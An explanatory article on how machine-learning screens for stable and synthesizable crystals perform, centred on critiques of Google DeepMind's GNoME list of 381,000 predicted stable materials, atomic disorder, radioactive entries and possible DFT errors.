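Here $\Delta G$ is the energy change when the precursors form the target. $C_1$ compares this with the energy change for the most favourable unwanted product of the same precursors, and $C_2$ measures how readily the target reacts with leftover precursors to form impurities. A lower Γ means a more selective recipe. Schlesinger and colleagues fitted the weights to 2,495 published reactions that make ternary oxides (oxygen plus two other elements), and Γ was below 100 meV per atom for 92% of them.

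Γ distinguishes two of those oxides that have almost the same hull distance. LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃ are 31 and 33 meV per atom above the hull, but their reported recipes have Γ values of 102 and 40. The precursors for LaNb₃O₉ have a much stronger tendency to form a different compound, LaNbO₄. Chemists have nevertheless made both LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃, so 100 is not an absolute limit for Γ, just as it is not for hull distance.

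The main test used 2,673 hypothetical ternary oxides that an AI model had generated. Of these, 1,057 (40%) were less than 100 meV per atom above the hull. Only 427 (16%) also had at least one possible recipe with Γ below 100. The Γ threshold therefore rules out about 60% of the compounds near the hull as unlikely to form by a selective route.

The four learned models gave very different answers. The table shows the share of crystals that each one classified as synthesizable.

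| Model | Input | All 2,673 crystals | Less than 100 meV/atom above the hull | More than 200 meV/atom above the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PU-CGNF | Composition | 77% | 89% | 56% |
| SynCoTrain | Structure | 72% | 77% | 66% |
| PU-CGCNN | Structure | 50% | 58% | 39% |
| SynthNN | Composition | 14% | 23% | Close to zero |

SynCoTrain's predictions barely change as the hull distance rises, and two of the other models still accept many crystals that would be exceptional if anyone made them. Only SynthNN rejects nearly all of these. Its predictions also become clearly less favourable as Γ rises, while those of the other three models change little. But SynthNN accepts only a quarter of the 136 crystals that were computed to be stable, so it may reject too many crystals that could be made. The difference may come from the training data. SynthNN learned to distinguish known compounds from artificial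 formulas, while the other models learned from hypothetical database entries, which may look more like real compounds.

However, the study tests the models against thermodynamic rules rather than laboratory results. A model that had correctly learned that chemists can make some high-energy crystals by unusual routes would therefore score badly. Γ also covers only recipes with two solid precursors and ignores how fast atoms move and how new crystals start to grow.

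### Why missing failures limit every test

Schlesinger and colleagues chose thermodynamic rules as the yardstick for lack of recorded failures. Successes alone show how many synthesised compounds a filter would have kept, but not how many impossible ones it would also have let through. What a laboratory wants to know is the chance that it can make a compound, given that the compound is near the hull:

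$$P(\text{makeable} \mid \text{near hull}) = \frac{P(\text{near hull} \mid \text{makeable})}{P(\text{near hull})} \times P(\text{makeable})$$

The surveys of known crystals put the numerator of the fraction between about 0.84 and 0.95. The denominator is 0.40 in the pool of generated oxides. If makeable oxides in that pool resemble known crystals, keeping only those near the hull multiplies the share of makeable ones by between 2.1 and 2.4. The last term, the share of the whole pool that is makeable, is unknown. If it is 1%, about 2% of the shortlist is makeable, and if it is 30%, about two thirds is. The filter could be working equally well in both cases, and the record of successes isn't enough to distinguish them.

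Testing predictions on later discoveries helps only partly. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues trained their model on crystals reported up to August 2018 and tested it on 12,784 from 2019 to 2025, of which only 130 had an ICSD match. The model picked 121 of the 130, and about 10% of its picks had a match, compared with 1% of the test set. For PU-CGCNN and SynCoTrain, retrained on the same data, between 2% and 3% of picks had a match. These comparisons come from the team that developed the best-performing model. An unmatched pick isn't necessarily a mistake. The team reports that two unmatched crystals with high scores, one of them the fluoride BaYb₂F₈, were synthesised in 2025.

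*Generative design of inorganic materials* (Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls existing methods for predicting synthesizability unreliable. Among other remedies, it recommends training a model to treat compounds that are computed to be stable but have never been made as negative examples. That would give the model more data, but it would also teach it that compounds nobody has made can't be made. The paper also suggests feeding failed attempts from automated laboratories back into the predictor, which addresses the missing data more directly.

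### Why accurate models still pick unstable crystals

The learned models that estimate energies have a related problem, but researchers can measure their false positives because every candidate can be checked with DFT. A small average error doesn't guarantee a high hit rate (the share of picks that are right). If a crystal is 300 meV per atom above the hull, a model that underestimates this distance by 100 meV still correctly rejects it. If a crystal is only 10 meV per atom above the hull, an underestimate of 20 meV makes it a false positive.

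Riebesell and colleagues found that a modified version of CGCNN, an older model, had a lower average error than the original (113 versus 138 meV per atom) but also a lower hit rate (39% versus 44%). More of the modified version's predictions were close to the threshold.

The Matbench Discovery leaderboard of April 2026 still shows this mismatch. "Speed-up" in this table is the hit rate divided by the share of stable crystals in the pool, so choosing at random scores 1.

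| Model | Average error (meV/atom) | Hit rate | Share of stable crystals found | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN-30M-OAM (highest hit rate) | 18 | 93% | 92% | 6.1 |
| Allegro-OAM-L | 22 | 87% | 92% | 5.7 |
| ORB v2 | 28 | 92% | 84% | 6.0 |
| GNoME | 35 | 84% | 81% | 5.5 |
| CHGNet | 63 | 51% | 76% | 3.4 |

ORB v2 has a larger average error than Allegro-OAM-L but a higher hit rate, partly because it accepts fewer crystals and misses more of the stable ones. The speed-up in this test can't exceed about 6.5, because about 15% of the pool is stable and no hit rate can exceed 100%. The best models are close to that limit. A pool with a smaller share of stable crystals would have a higher limit and be a harder test.

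CHGNet's place in the table also matters for the comparison of synthesizability models, because Schlesinger and colleagues used CHGNet to calculate their hull distances. They recalculated 100 of the crystals with DFT and found that CHGNet's energies were on average about 25 to 35 meV per atom too low. With DFT energies, fewer of the generated oxides would probably have counted as near the hull.

Matbench Discovery also allows a direct test of stricter selection. One model in the study by Riebesell and colleagues, eqV2 S DeNS, had a hit rate of 77% across its roughly 37,000 picks. Among the 10,000 crystals it ranked as most stable, the speed-up rose from 5.0 to 6.3, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 97%. Stricter selection therefore improved the results, the opposite of what a Goodhart failure would produce. This finding applies only to the link between model and DFT, because DFT supplied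 the correct answers.

### What specialists knew before November 2023

The main limits of the filter had been in the literature for years when Google DeepMind published GNoME in November 2023. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a low energy is "not a sufficient criterion for synthesis", and noted that computational searches were often based on the assumption that it was. In a news release about the survey, Berkeley Lab (2016) quoted Sun as saying that making metastable materials in the laboratory was a matter of "trial and error". The 2018 paper on the amorphous limit began with the statement that no rigorous metric could identify which compounds chemists can make.

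Bartel's 2022 review shows that disorder and missing competitors were also known problems. Anyone who presented compounds on the computed hull as new materials was therefore ignoring published warnings.

The literature was much less informative about how often such a list would be wrong. The 2016 comparison with hypothetical structures covered only binary oxides, and only polymorphs above the hull, not new compounds computed to lie on it. Nobody knew what share of the compounds on the hull could not be made. The survey left out disordered crystals and had not measured how many crystals predicted to be ordered would turn out to be disordered.

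## GNoME and its 381,000 stable crystals

An unknown error rate matters more when the list is long. In November 2023, Google DeepMind's *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 381,000 new crystals on the convex hull, raising the total from about 48,000 to 421,000. GNoME, the system's name, is short for graph networks for materials exploration.

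### From known crystals to a new hull

The search started from the 2021 versions of two databases of calculations, the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD). Merchant and colleagues generated candidates in two ways.

One method was to swap elements in a crystal from these databases. An older statistical model estimated how readily one ion replaces another in known compounds, so it gave low odds to uncommon elements. Merchant and colleagues removed much of that penalty to move away from known chemistry. They also added partial substitution, which replaces only some of an element's atoms. For example, swapping half the B atoms in A₂B₂O₆ gives A₂BB′O₆, which has one more element and often less symmetry than a full swap would give. At first they kept only partial substitutions in which the common ionic charges added up to zero, but they later dropped this rule to get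 more candidates. A substitution counted only if neither database already listed its composition. This method produced more than a billion candidates, and 232,477 of the 381,000 final crystals (61%) trace back to a partial substitution.

The other route began with a chemical formula and no structure. A model estimated from the formula whether a stable crystal was likely. If the estimate came within 50 meV per atom of stability, software generated 100 random arrangements of the atoms for DFT to relax.

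A graph network filtered the candidates from the substitution route. It represents each atom in a crystal as a point, links atoms less than 4 ångströms apart, passes information along the links several times and outputs an energy. The first version was trained on about 69,000 Materials Project calculations and had an average error of 21 meV per atom. A substituted crystal starts with its parent's cell size, which is often wrong for the new elements, so the network predicted each candidate's energy at 20 volumes between 80% and 120% of the original, and the developers kept the lowest. They also trained ten networks separately and used the median prediction. The lowest of 20 imperfect predictions is usually too low, because choosing the minimum favours predictions that err low (regressional Goodhart). The cut-off of 50 meV per atom was generous too. Both choices let more bad candidates through,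 which was sensible at this stage because DFT would catch them later, while any good candidate rejected here would be lost.

For each composition, the developers ran a DFT calculation with PBE on the structure with the lowest predicted energy. They then added the DFT results to the training data, retrained the network and used the new stable crystals as starting points for more substitutions. The hit rate measures only how often the DFT results matched the network's predictions of stability. Over six rounds, it rose from under 6% to above 80% for the substitution route and from under 3% to 33% for the formula route. The network's average error fell to 11 meV per atom.

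The feedback also makes GNoME more than a filter. If PBE wrongly makes a compound look stable, the retrained network is more likely to select similar compounds in the next round, and the compound itself becomes a template for more of them. Errors could therefore multiply between rounds as well as pass the final cut-off. At most about one candidate in 2,600 ended up on the hull. Gui and colleagues' reasoning implies that selection this strong is enough for a flaw confined to the top thousandth of the ranking to matter.

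DFT calculations placed 2.2 million structures below the hull that earlier databases had defined. But those structures also compete with one another, and when Merchant and colleagues redrew the hull to include them all, only 381,000 were on it. The other 83% are therefore not stable even by the DFT standard. At least 5,000 compounds previously counted as stable also dropped off the hull, and Merchant and colleagues warn that future discoveries could displace GNoME's crystals in the same way.

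### What DeepMind claimed

In the abstract, Merchant and colleagues call the result an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". In the closing paragraph, they list transitions between competing polymorphs, dynamical stability, configurational entropy and, "ultimately, synthesizability" as open problems. The two passages are consistent if "stable" means "on the hull according to DFT". But someone who read only the abstract would probably take "known to humanity" to mean that the materials exist.

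The company's public announcement left out those open problems. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, wrote that GNoME had "multiplied the number of technologically viable materials known to humanity" and that its 2.2 million crystals were "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". They don't show how they calculated the 800 years, but it is consistent with the rate they give for earlier computational projects, which had added 28,000 materials in a decade. At that rate, 2.2 million would take about 790 years. However, the 28,000 were all on the hull, so the comparable number for GNoME is 381,000, which would take about 136 years. Both figures are based on computed materials, whether or not anyone has made them.

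Berkeley Lab (2023) used more careful wording when it announced on the same day that 380,000 GNoME crystals would join the Materials Project, describing them as structures that the researchers "predict are stable". The download page for the data, Google DeepMind's *Materials Discovery* (2023), also has a disclaimer that they are "for theoretical modeling only", although the top of the page refers to "the discovery of 381,000 novel stable materials". Jonathan Godwin, a machine-learning engineer who left DeepMind in 2022 to found a materials company, told Nature in October 2025 that 2.2 million things nobody had synthesised could not plausibly be called new materials.

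### Cheetham and Seshadri's critique

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gave the most detailed response in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*. They proposed that a prediction should be credible (chemists could make a material with that composition and structure), be novel (more than a trivial extension of known compounds) and show some evidence of utility. They reported "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three.

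They began with the first 250 of the 2,047 entries then in GNoME Explorer, a section of the Materials Project's website. They were looking for obvious problems, so these examples don't indicate how common each problem is. One entry was listed as Ac(ErB₈)₃. Rewriting the formula as AcEr₃(B₆)₄ makes it clear that the compound is a hexaboride of actinium and erbium, and chemists already know hexaborides of many similar metals. Another entry, K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂, has almost the same structure as a known phosphate, K₃Nd(PO₄)₂, and arsenates often share the structures of phosphates.

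Cheetham and Seshadri complained most often about atomic order. In TbSmSeO₂, GNoME's structure puts terbium and samarium on separate sites, although the two ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. They considered it virtually certain that the metals would mix at random, which would give the material the structure of a known compound, La₂SeO₂. A later estimate was that 80–84% of GNoME's crystals would be disordered, and Cubuk told Nature that many of the ordered structures would probably turn out to be disordered.

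To see how far the problem extended, they compared the symmetry of all 384,870 entries in DeepMind's downloadable list with that of the ICSD's crystals. A crystal's space group is its full set of symmetries, and a centrosymmetric group includes inversion through a point. The two most common space groups in the ICSD, Pnma and P2₁/c, are both centrosymmetric and each account for about 8% of its structures, compared with 1.6% and 0.7% of GNoME's list. GNoME's four most common groups cover 35% of its list, and all four lack a centre of inversion. The ICSD's 24 most common groups include only one group without one, which accounts for about 1% of structures.

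Cheetham and Seshadri's comparison shows that GNoME's list differs greatly from the experimental record. They mainly attribute this to the placing of similar atoms on separate sites, which lowers a crystal's symmetry. But the comparison doesn't show whether selection caused the difference, because most of the final crystals came from partial substitution, which tends to lower symmetry before any energy is calculated. Testing whether the stability screen widened the difference would require the space groups of the candidates that failed it.

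They also drew ten entries at random from the full list and found a known relative of every one in the ICSD, usually with higher symmetry. They discuss four of the ten in detail:

| GNoME entry | Known relative | How they are related |
|---|---|---|
| Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈ | Ge₃.₉Nb₂₀.₄Rh₅.₉ | Same structure type and space group, with different elements |
| Cu₈P₄SrTm | CaCu₄P₂ | Strontium and thulium take the place of calcium |
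| Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ | Zr₄Ir₂N | Hafnium and niobium take the place of some zirconium |
| Ac₄P₈S₂₈Tl₈ | La₂P₄S₁₄Rb₄ | Actinium replaces lanthanum, and thallium replaces rubidium |

They praised the first prediction, calling it impressive that the method could find new compositions in that structure type. They doubted the second because thulium normally has a charge of +3 and would add electrons that the copper is unlikely to accept.

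If 26% of the entries on the whole list had no known relative, a random sample of ten would miss all of them, as this sample did, only about 5% of the time. Most entries therefore probably have a known relative, though tens of thousands could still lack one. Merchant and colleagues counted 45,500 new structural prototypes among GNoME's crystals, and a sample of ten is too small to rule that out. Cheetham and Seshadri expected few truly new structure types. Part of the disagreement may come from how new structures are counted, because an ordered arrangement of two similar metals can qualify as a new prototype even if the disordered material would have a known structure.

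The most obvious obstacle to using the compounds was radioactivity. About 11% of the list was highly radioactive, including 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium and a further 23,529 containing technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The first three elements are available only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium-227. Cheetham and Seshadri argued that the remaining entries weren't yet materials either, because nobody had demonstrated a function for them. GNoME's developers had named 528 possible lithium-ion conductors, but Cheetham and Seshadri objected that the examples contained "soft" anions such as telluride or iodide, which let lithium move easily but usually break down at the voltages a battery needs.

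Cheetham and Seshadri still found the compositions credible overall and wrote that this "gives us confidence that the underlying approach is sound". They had yet to find a strikingly novel compound but expected the list to contain some. They recommended building in chemical knowledge, for example that the rare-earth elements behave alike, and checking predictions against the literature before announcing them.

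### Did the search exploit errors in DFT?

Cheetham and Seshadri's example of TbSmF₃₀ is more troubling than an unsurprising relative of a known compound. It has 30 fluorine atoms for two metal atoms. Terbium and samarium, with their usual charges of +3, can together bind six fluoride ions, which leaves 24 fluorine atoms. In the predicted structure, many of these form F₂ molecules, as in fluorine gas. Some sit alone in the crystal and others bridge the metal atoms. No known fluoride has these features, and Cheetham and Seshadri thought it highly improbable that the compound could exist at ordinary pressure.

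They suggest that such entries may come from the difficulty of assigning an energy to an element that is a gas. The effect on TbSmF₃₀ would be large. Suppose its competitors are the two ordinary fluorides and fluorine:

$$\mathrm{TbSmF_{30} \rightarrow TbF_3 + SmF_3 + 12\,F_2}$$

Of the 32 atoms on the right, 24 are in F₂. If the calculation made pure fluorine look 40 meV per atom less stable than it is, relative to the other phases, TbSmF₃₀ would seem 30 meV per atom more stable than it is. Such errors largely cancel when compounds are compared with each other, but a crystal with surplus fluorine must also be compared with a pure element, and Kothakonda and colleagues found PBE much less accurate for comparisons of that kind. The empirical corrections might increase the error if an adjustment meant for fluoride ions is also applied to fluorine atoms in F₂ molecules.

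Another possible explanation is that the hull is calculated at absolute zero, so it leaves out the large amount of entropy a gas gains at room temperature. DFT could then be roughly right about TbSmF₃₀ near absolute zero but useless for predicting whether a chemist could store it at room temperature. This would be a documented omission, whereas a wrong fluorine energy would mean that the search had exploited an error in DFT. Calculating the fluorine reference with a more accurate method would help to distinguish the two explanations.

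Cheetham and Seshadri mention other entries that, like TbSmF₃₀, have a large excess of anions, but they don't count them. In 404 Media's article on the critique, *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, the chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London picked out H₂O₁₁, which has the atoms of one water molecule and five oxygen molecules. These compounds look like the flawed minority in the invented pool, a recognisable family whose stability the calculation overestimates. A rule that charges must balance would have excluded TbSmF₃₀, but Merchant and colleagues had found such rules too strict because they also exclude real compounds such as Li₁₅Si₄.

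Merchant and colleagues recalculated some of the crystals with the r2SCAN functional to check that the search had not "overfit simulation parameters". Of GNoME's two- and three-element crystals, 84% remained stable, compared with 90% of those in the Materials Project. Of the four-element crystals they tested, 86.8% remained stable.

If GNoME had mostly been finding flaws peculiar to PBE, far more of its crystals should have failed. Its failure rate differs from the Materials Project's by six percentage points. Regression to the mean would explain some of that, since the search selected crystals for low PBE energies, while many of the Materials Project's structures came from experiments. The two collections also contain different chemistry. Even if exploiting PBE's flaws caused the whole difference, it would affect only about one in 17 of the two- and three-element crystals.

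The recheck covers less than it seems to. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) reports that 87.4% of GNoME's released crystals contain four or five elements, so the comparison with the Materials Project concerns a small part of the list. An average can also hide poor results for one family of crystals, such as the four-element transition-metal oxides, for which Aduru found that PBE and r2SCAN disagreed unusually often. And r2SCAN can't reveal errors it shares with PBE.

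Changing the functional also does not test whether the hull is complete. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) re-examined 894 crystals from a different automated search, all within 1 meV per atom of the hull according to PBE. Only 298 were stable on complete PBE phase diagrams, and 166 of those also had stable vibrations. Duplicates in the original list account for part of the drop, but both stages of the hull comparison used PBE.

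Data that DeepMind has released would allow a more informative test. Researchers could group the two- and three-element crystals by how far PBE places them below their competitors, then compare the groups' r2SCAN pass rates. If PBE is a good guide, crystals with the largest margins should pass most often. A pass rate that fell at the largest margins would indicate a Goodhart failure. The data should also show whether TbSmF₃₀ passed, since it has three elements.

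### DeepMind's replies and the 736 matches

Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by "all claims" in the paper. It said that GNoME represented "orders of magnitude more candidate materials than were previously known to science", that scientists had independently synthesised hundreds of them and that the reuse of known structure types was by design. The word "candidate" makes this a weaker claim than the abstract's, and Cheetham and Seshadri did not dispute it. But that October, in the conference talk *Scaling up materials discovery via deep learning*, Aykol (2024), a DeepMind co-author of the GNoME paper, still presented more than 400,000 "new stable inorganic materials".

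The point about known structure types has some merit. A new set of elements in an old structure can have new properties, and many useful materials belong to large families that share one structure. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 GNoME entries with formulas recorded in the ICSD since 1980. Only 3.6% used a set of elements that appeared there, but 76.8% had the same proportions as a known compound when the elements' identities were ignored. *Probing the limits* cautions against judging novelty by missing sets of elements alone, because databases contain few compounds of four or five elements and a missing entry doesn't show that nobody has reported the compound.

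As evidence, DeepMind has most often cited GNoME's matches with experiments. In January 2023, Merchant and colleagues searched the ICSD for GNoME's compositions and found 4,235, though software could read only 4,180 of them. They compared the structures and found 736 matches, which they describe as a probable lower bound because their criteria were strict. The remaining 3,444 aren't necessarily wrong predictions, because the search rounded fractional formulas to whole numbers and could have paired a GNoME crystal with a disordered relative or a different polymorph.

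In the announcement of GNoME, Merchant and Cubuk wrote that external researchers had created 736 of its "new materials", "demonstrating that our model's predictions of stable crystals accurately reflect reality". According to the paper's methods section, only 184 of the 736 were discoveries made since the project began, a detail the announcement omits. The other 552 were evidently already in the experimental record but missing from the databases that GNoME started from. They support the method's credibility, because GNoME found real crystals that were not in its starting data, but they are not evidence that it found new materials.

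Even as evidence of credibility, the 736 successes don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many of GNoME's crystals chemists have tried to make. The same number would be excellent for 1,000 attempts, but for 20,000 it would mean that more than 96% failed. Most of these chemists weren't testing GNoME's predictions at all. Dividing 736 by all 381,000 crystals, which gives 0.2%, doesn't produce a success rate either, because nobody has tried to make most of them.

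The match count also lacks a baseline. GNoME's candidates imitate known structures, so some would match experiments even without a stability screen. A fairer test would compare the share of candidates that matched later experiments across three groups from the same pool: those that DFT placed on the hull, 50 meV per atom above it and 100 meV per atom above it. A much higher match rate for the group on the hull would be good evidence that the screen works. Merchant and colleagues report a related check on 3,182 compositions added to the Materials Project after their 2021 snapshot. GNoME's database contained 2,202 of them, and 91% of those also matched on structure. This shows that the search found many of the compositions that others later explored, but the Materials Project includes predicted crystals, so the check is not purely against experiments.

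Later work hasn't filled the gap. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used the ICSD to identify 17 crystals that chemists had recently made among the 554,054 in DeepMind's expanded list. It also applied a machine-learning model that classified 347,833 of the structures, or 63%, as synthesizable. Such models disagreed widely on the generated oxides, so that percentage can't replace laboratory results.

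Google DeepMind's best evidence comes from chemists who tried to make predicted compounds. In *Efficient Exploratory Synthesis of Quaternary Cesium Chlorides Guided by In Silico Predictions* (2024), Miura, Aykol and colleagues worked with several of GNoME's developers on compounds of caesium, chlorine and two other elements. They chose targets by computed stability and by whether suitable starting powders were available, then heated the powders in an X-ray beam to see which phases formed. They made one new compound, Cs₂LiIrCl₆, and new polymorphs of Cs₂LiCrCl₆ and Cs₂LiRuCl₆. They also reported failed attempts.

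That is the right kind of experiment, because it starts from predictions and records what happens to them. But the chemistry is favourable, because lithium has a charge of +1 in these compounds and the third metal a charge of +3, which is a clear reason for them to occupy separate sites. Success there provides little evidence about entries that rely on separating terbium from samarium. The chemists also chose targets with available powders, so the result reflects their judgement as well as the hull distance.

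### The three questions applied to GNoME

It is still unknown whether GNoME's screen became a less reliable guide to synthesis as selection became stricter, because finding out would require synthesis success rates at two or more cut-offs. The r2SCAN results make it unlikely that selection often favoured crystals because of PBE's own errors. The crystals with surplus fluorine or oxygen suggest a smaller failure of this type, but the evidence is incomplete. Showing that selection made these crystals more common would require counting them among the rejected candidates too, and DeepMind's public release covers only crystals within 1 meV per atom of the hull.

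GNoME's developers listed most of these gaps in their closing paragraph, and Cheetham and Seshadri could cite a 2006 study on the problem with gases, but nobody had measured how many entries each gap would affect in a list made this way. Accurate wording would have removed most of the complaint, since the evidence supports the claim that "PBE places these 381,000 ordered structures on the hull". But TbSmF₃₀ would still be on the list, and although a chemist would reject it at a glance, a program searching the list for useful properties would not.

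The answer is different for novelty, because GNoME also selected on a proxy for it. The substitution route accepted only compositions absent from the Materials Project and OQMD. An easy way to meet this condition is to take a stable compound and replace some of one metal with a very similar metal. The formula is new but the energy barely changes, so the candidate is likely to stay near the hull. A search that rewards both a new formula and a low energy will therefore tend to collect trivial variations. That would be a Goodhart effect on novelty. It would explain why all ten of the random entries had known relatives, but a candidate pool full of such variations from the start would explain this too. Distinguishing the two would again require a sample of the rejected candidates, which is missing. Rewording the claim helps only partly, since a chemist looking for something new still has to search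 through the variations.

The complaint about usefulness concerns presentation, because the calculation never assessed usefulness, and calling the entries "candidate compounds" would answer it. Researchers also disagree about whether such a long list is worth having. Cheetham and Seshadri welcomed the idea of a larger repository, because most breakthroughs in their field have come from exploring compounds that were already known. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton University, told 404 Media that researchers know the properties of only a fraction of the roughly 50,000 inorganic crystals already on record, and she questioned the need for millions more. The radioactive entries are harder to defend on either view. The developers had weakened the search's bias against uncommon elements, which probably increased the number of radioactive entries, and excluding six elements would have removed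 all 41,667.

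## Atomic disorder in the GNoME list

Disordered compounds would be harder to remove from GNoME's list than radioactive ones, because no single element causes disorder and it may affect most of the entries. Disorder is also the most likely case of extremal Goodhart in this dispute. Hull distance may stop indicating real stability in crystals where several similar elements can occupy the same sites, and a search over many elements will find many such crystals.

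### Why the calculation returns an ordered crystal

Crystallographers record disorder by listing the proportion of each element on a site. In a mixed crystal of sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, the two metals share the same sites at random, and the structure file might list each of these sites as 50% sodium and 50% potassium. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that these percentages describe a statistical distribution over the whole crystal, in which each site holds one atom or the other. A DFT calculation repeats one cell exactly, so a small cell with one sodium and one potassium atom represents a crystal in which the two alternate regularly.

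A larger cell would allow less regular arrangements, but the calculation still wouldn't favour disorder. Each arrangement has its own energy, and a stability screen keeps the lowest-energy one it finds, even if its advantage at absolute zero is only a hundredth of a meV. Real crystals become disordered because irregular arrangements vastly outnumber regular ones. If all the arrangements have nearly the same energy, a hot crystal will almost never be in the one perfectly ordered arrangement.

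Similar elements can easily trade places in a crystal, because swapping two atoms with the same charge and almost the same size barely changes the bonds around them. Elements that differ more in size and charge tend to stay on their own sites, even at furnace temperatures. Strontium and titanium in SrTiO₃, for example, seldom swap.

### What mixing is worth in TbSmSeO₂

TbSmSeO₂ is the GNoME entry whose metals Cheetham and Seshadri considered virtually certain to mix. The radii of the two ions are 0.92 and 0.96 ångströms. Peng and Zhong (2026), in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, give the formula for ideal mixing, in which every arrangement is equally likely. The entropy per shared site is

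$$\Delta S = -k_B \sum_i x_i \ln x_i$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $x_i$ is the fraction of the sites that element $i$ occupies. For half terbium and half samarium, this is $k_B \ln 2$, or about 0.06 meV per kelvin. At 1,273 K (1,000 °C), a realistic furnace temperature, the $T\Delta S$ term is 76 meV per shared site. Two of the five atoms in the formula are on shared sites, so mixing is worth about 30 meV per atom. That is twice the median hull distance that Sun and colleagues found for known metastable crystals.

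Order can survive at 1,273 K only if separating terbium from samarium lowers the energy by more than those 30 meV per atom. Cheetham and Seshadri don't report this ordering energy, so the temperature at which the crystal would become disordered is uncertain. Dividing a trial value by the mixing entropy gives a rough estimate. An ordering energy of 5 meV per atom could keep the crystal ordered only below about 210 K, and 10 meV only below about 420 K. Chemists usually make such solids at far higher temperatures, and cooling the crystal afterwards may not restore order, because atoms in a cold solid hardly move.

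The figure of 30 meV is an upper bound, because the arrangement is less random and its entropy is lower if certain atoms tend to be neighbours. Antypov, Collins and colleagues (2025) make this point about any entropy calculated from an average structure in *Classification and statistical analysis of structural disorder in crystalline materials*. TbSmSeO₂ should still come close to the bound, because there is little reason to expect terbium and samarium to favour particular neighbours.

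The calculation also leaves out this entropy when it compares the compound with a mixture of separate Tb₂SeO₂ and Sm₂SeO₂ crystals, which have no mixing entropy. The omission makes the ordered structure look too stable compared with the disordered one, but it makes the composition look less stable than it is. A screen can therefore reject a composition that would form readily as a disordered crystal. Johannes Margraf, a computational chemist at the University of Bayreuth, told Nature that ignoring disorder can cause both false negatives and false positives.

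### How extra elements multiply the ordered variants

Cheetham and Seshadri criticise entries such as TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄, which has twelve rare-earth atoms for every four of cobalt. Its general formula is Ln₃Co, where Ln is any rare-earth metal, and chemists already know Ln₃Co compounds for most of the rare earths. In a real sample, terbium, holmium and thulium would probably share the same sites, and changing their proportions would give slightly different versions of one phase. GNoME's search treats each set of proportions as a separate composition.

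The number of such compositions grows very quickly. Suppose 15 metals (yttrium and the lanthanides except promethium) are fully interchangeable in a cell with 12 rare-earth sites.

| Rare earths in the formula | Possible formulas | Mixing term per shared site at 1,273 K, equal shares (meV) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,155 | 76 |
| 3 | 25,025 | 121 |
| 4 | 225,225 | 152 |

TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄ is one of the 25,025 formulas with three rare earths. Under this assumption, all 251,420 formulas in the table describe a single disordered phase of variable composition, yet each could enter a database as a separate ordered crystal. An ordered variant needs only a tiny energy advantage over mixtures of its neighbours to be on the hull. Adding elements therefore increases both the number of misleading candidates and the entropy term that the calculation omits for each.

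Partial substitution doesn't always lead to this problem. It can also produce double perovskites, in which two metals often differ enough to occupy separate sites. Even these can be partly disordered. Leeman and colleagues mention Sr₂FeMoO₆, in which the amount of disorder between iron and molybdenum varies from sample to sample.

### How much of the list is probably disordered

In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh, Margraf and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on experimental records to estimate how common disorder is. Of the 219,719 ICSD structures they could process, 47% were disordered, including those with positional disorder, in which an atom is spread over several possible positions or a site is partly empty. They then removed the cases of positional disorder and kept only structures measured at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Of the remaining 118,684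 structures, 35% had elements sharing a site.

The classifier uses only the chemical formula. It represents each element as a list of numbers encoding its chemical character, processes the elements in order of electronegativity and outputs a probability that some of the elements share a site. It was right for 90% of the test structures, compared with 65% for labelling everything as ordered and 75% for a simpler rule based on the pair of elements most prone to mixing.

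Jakob and colleagues then applied it to two collections of computed crystals, using a balanced cut-off at a probability of 50% and a stricter one at 70%. The stricter cut-off had wrongly flagged just under 5% of the ordered structures in the test.

| Collection | Share with elements on shared sites |
|---|---|
| ICSD, after the exclusions | 35% (recorded) |
| Materials Project, compositions without an ICSD match | 39–47% (predicted) |
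| GNoME, expanded list | 80–84% (predicted) |

Nature reported that the last figure applied to about 380,000 stable compounds, but the calculation used DeepMind's expanded list of 554,054 structures within 1 meV per atom of the hull. The share among the 381,000 crystals on the hull could differ somewhat.

The classifier's accuracy on GNoME's list is also uncertain. Jakob and colleagues warn that GNoME's compositions differ greatly from the training data. They split the data by entry, and many compositions have more than one entry, so some test compositions probably appeared in training as well. Merchant and colleagues avoided this in their tests by assigning each composition entirely to either the training or the test set. The experimental labels can be wrong too. Most of the records come from X-ray diffraction, which does not easily distinguish elements with similar numbers of electrons.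 Leeman and colleagues describe mixed phosphates of nickel with zinc or cobalt in which neutron diffraction revealed partial order that would have been hard to detect with X-rays. Neighbouring rare earths are just as hard to tell apart, so crystallographers may have recorded some crystals containing them as disordered without clear evidence.

Even so, these errors would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. For the true share in GNoME's list to be no higher than 47%, the top of the Materials Project's range, the stricter version of the classifier would have to wrongly flag at least 62% of the ordered crystals, compared with under 5% in the test. The limited checks on new material also support the classifier. It flagged nine of the ten GNoME entries that Cheetham and Seshadri drew at random, and 16 of 23 compounds with known disordered forms from a robotic laboratory. The tenth GNoME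 entry, Ac₄P₈S₂₈Tl₈, contains actinium, and the ICSD has few compounds of such elements. The nine flagged entries include Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, whose structure type readily accommodates several metals on the same sites. Cheetham and Seshadri praised this prediction, so a prediction can be disordered and still be interesting.

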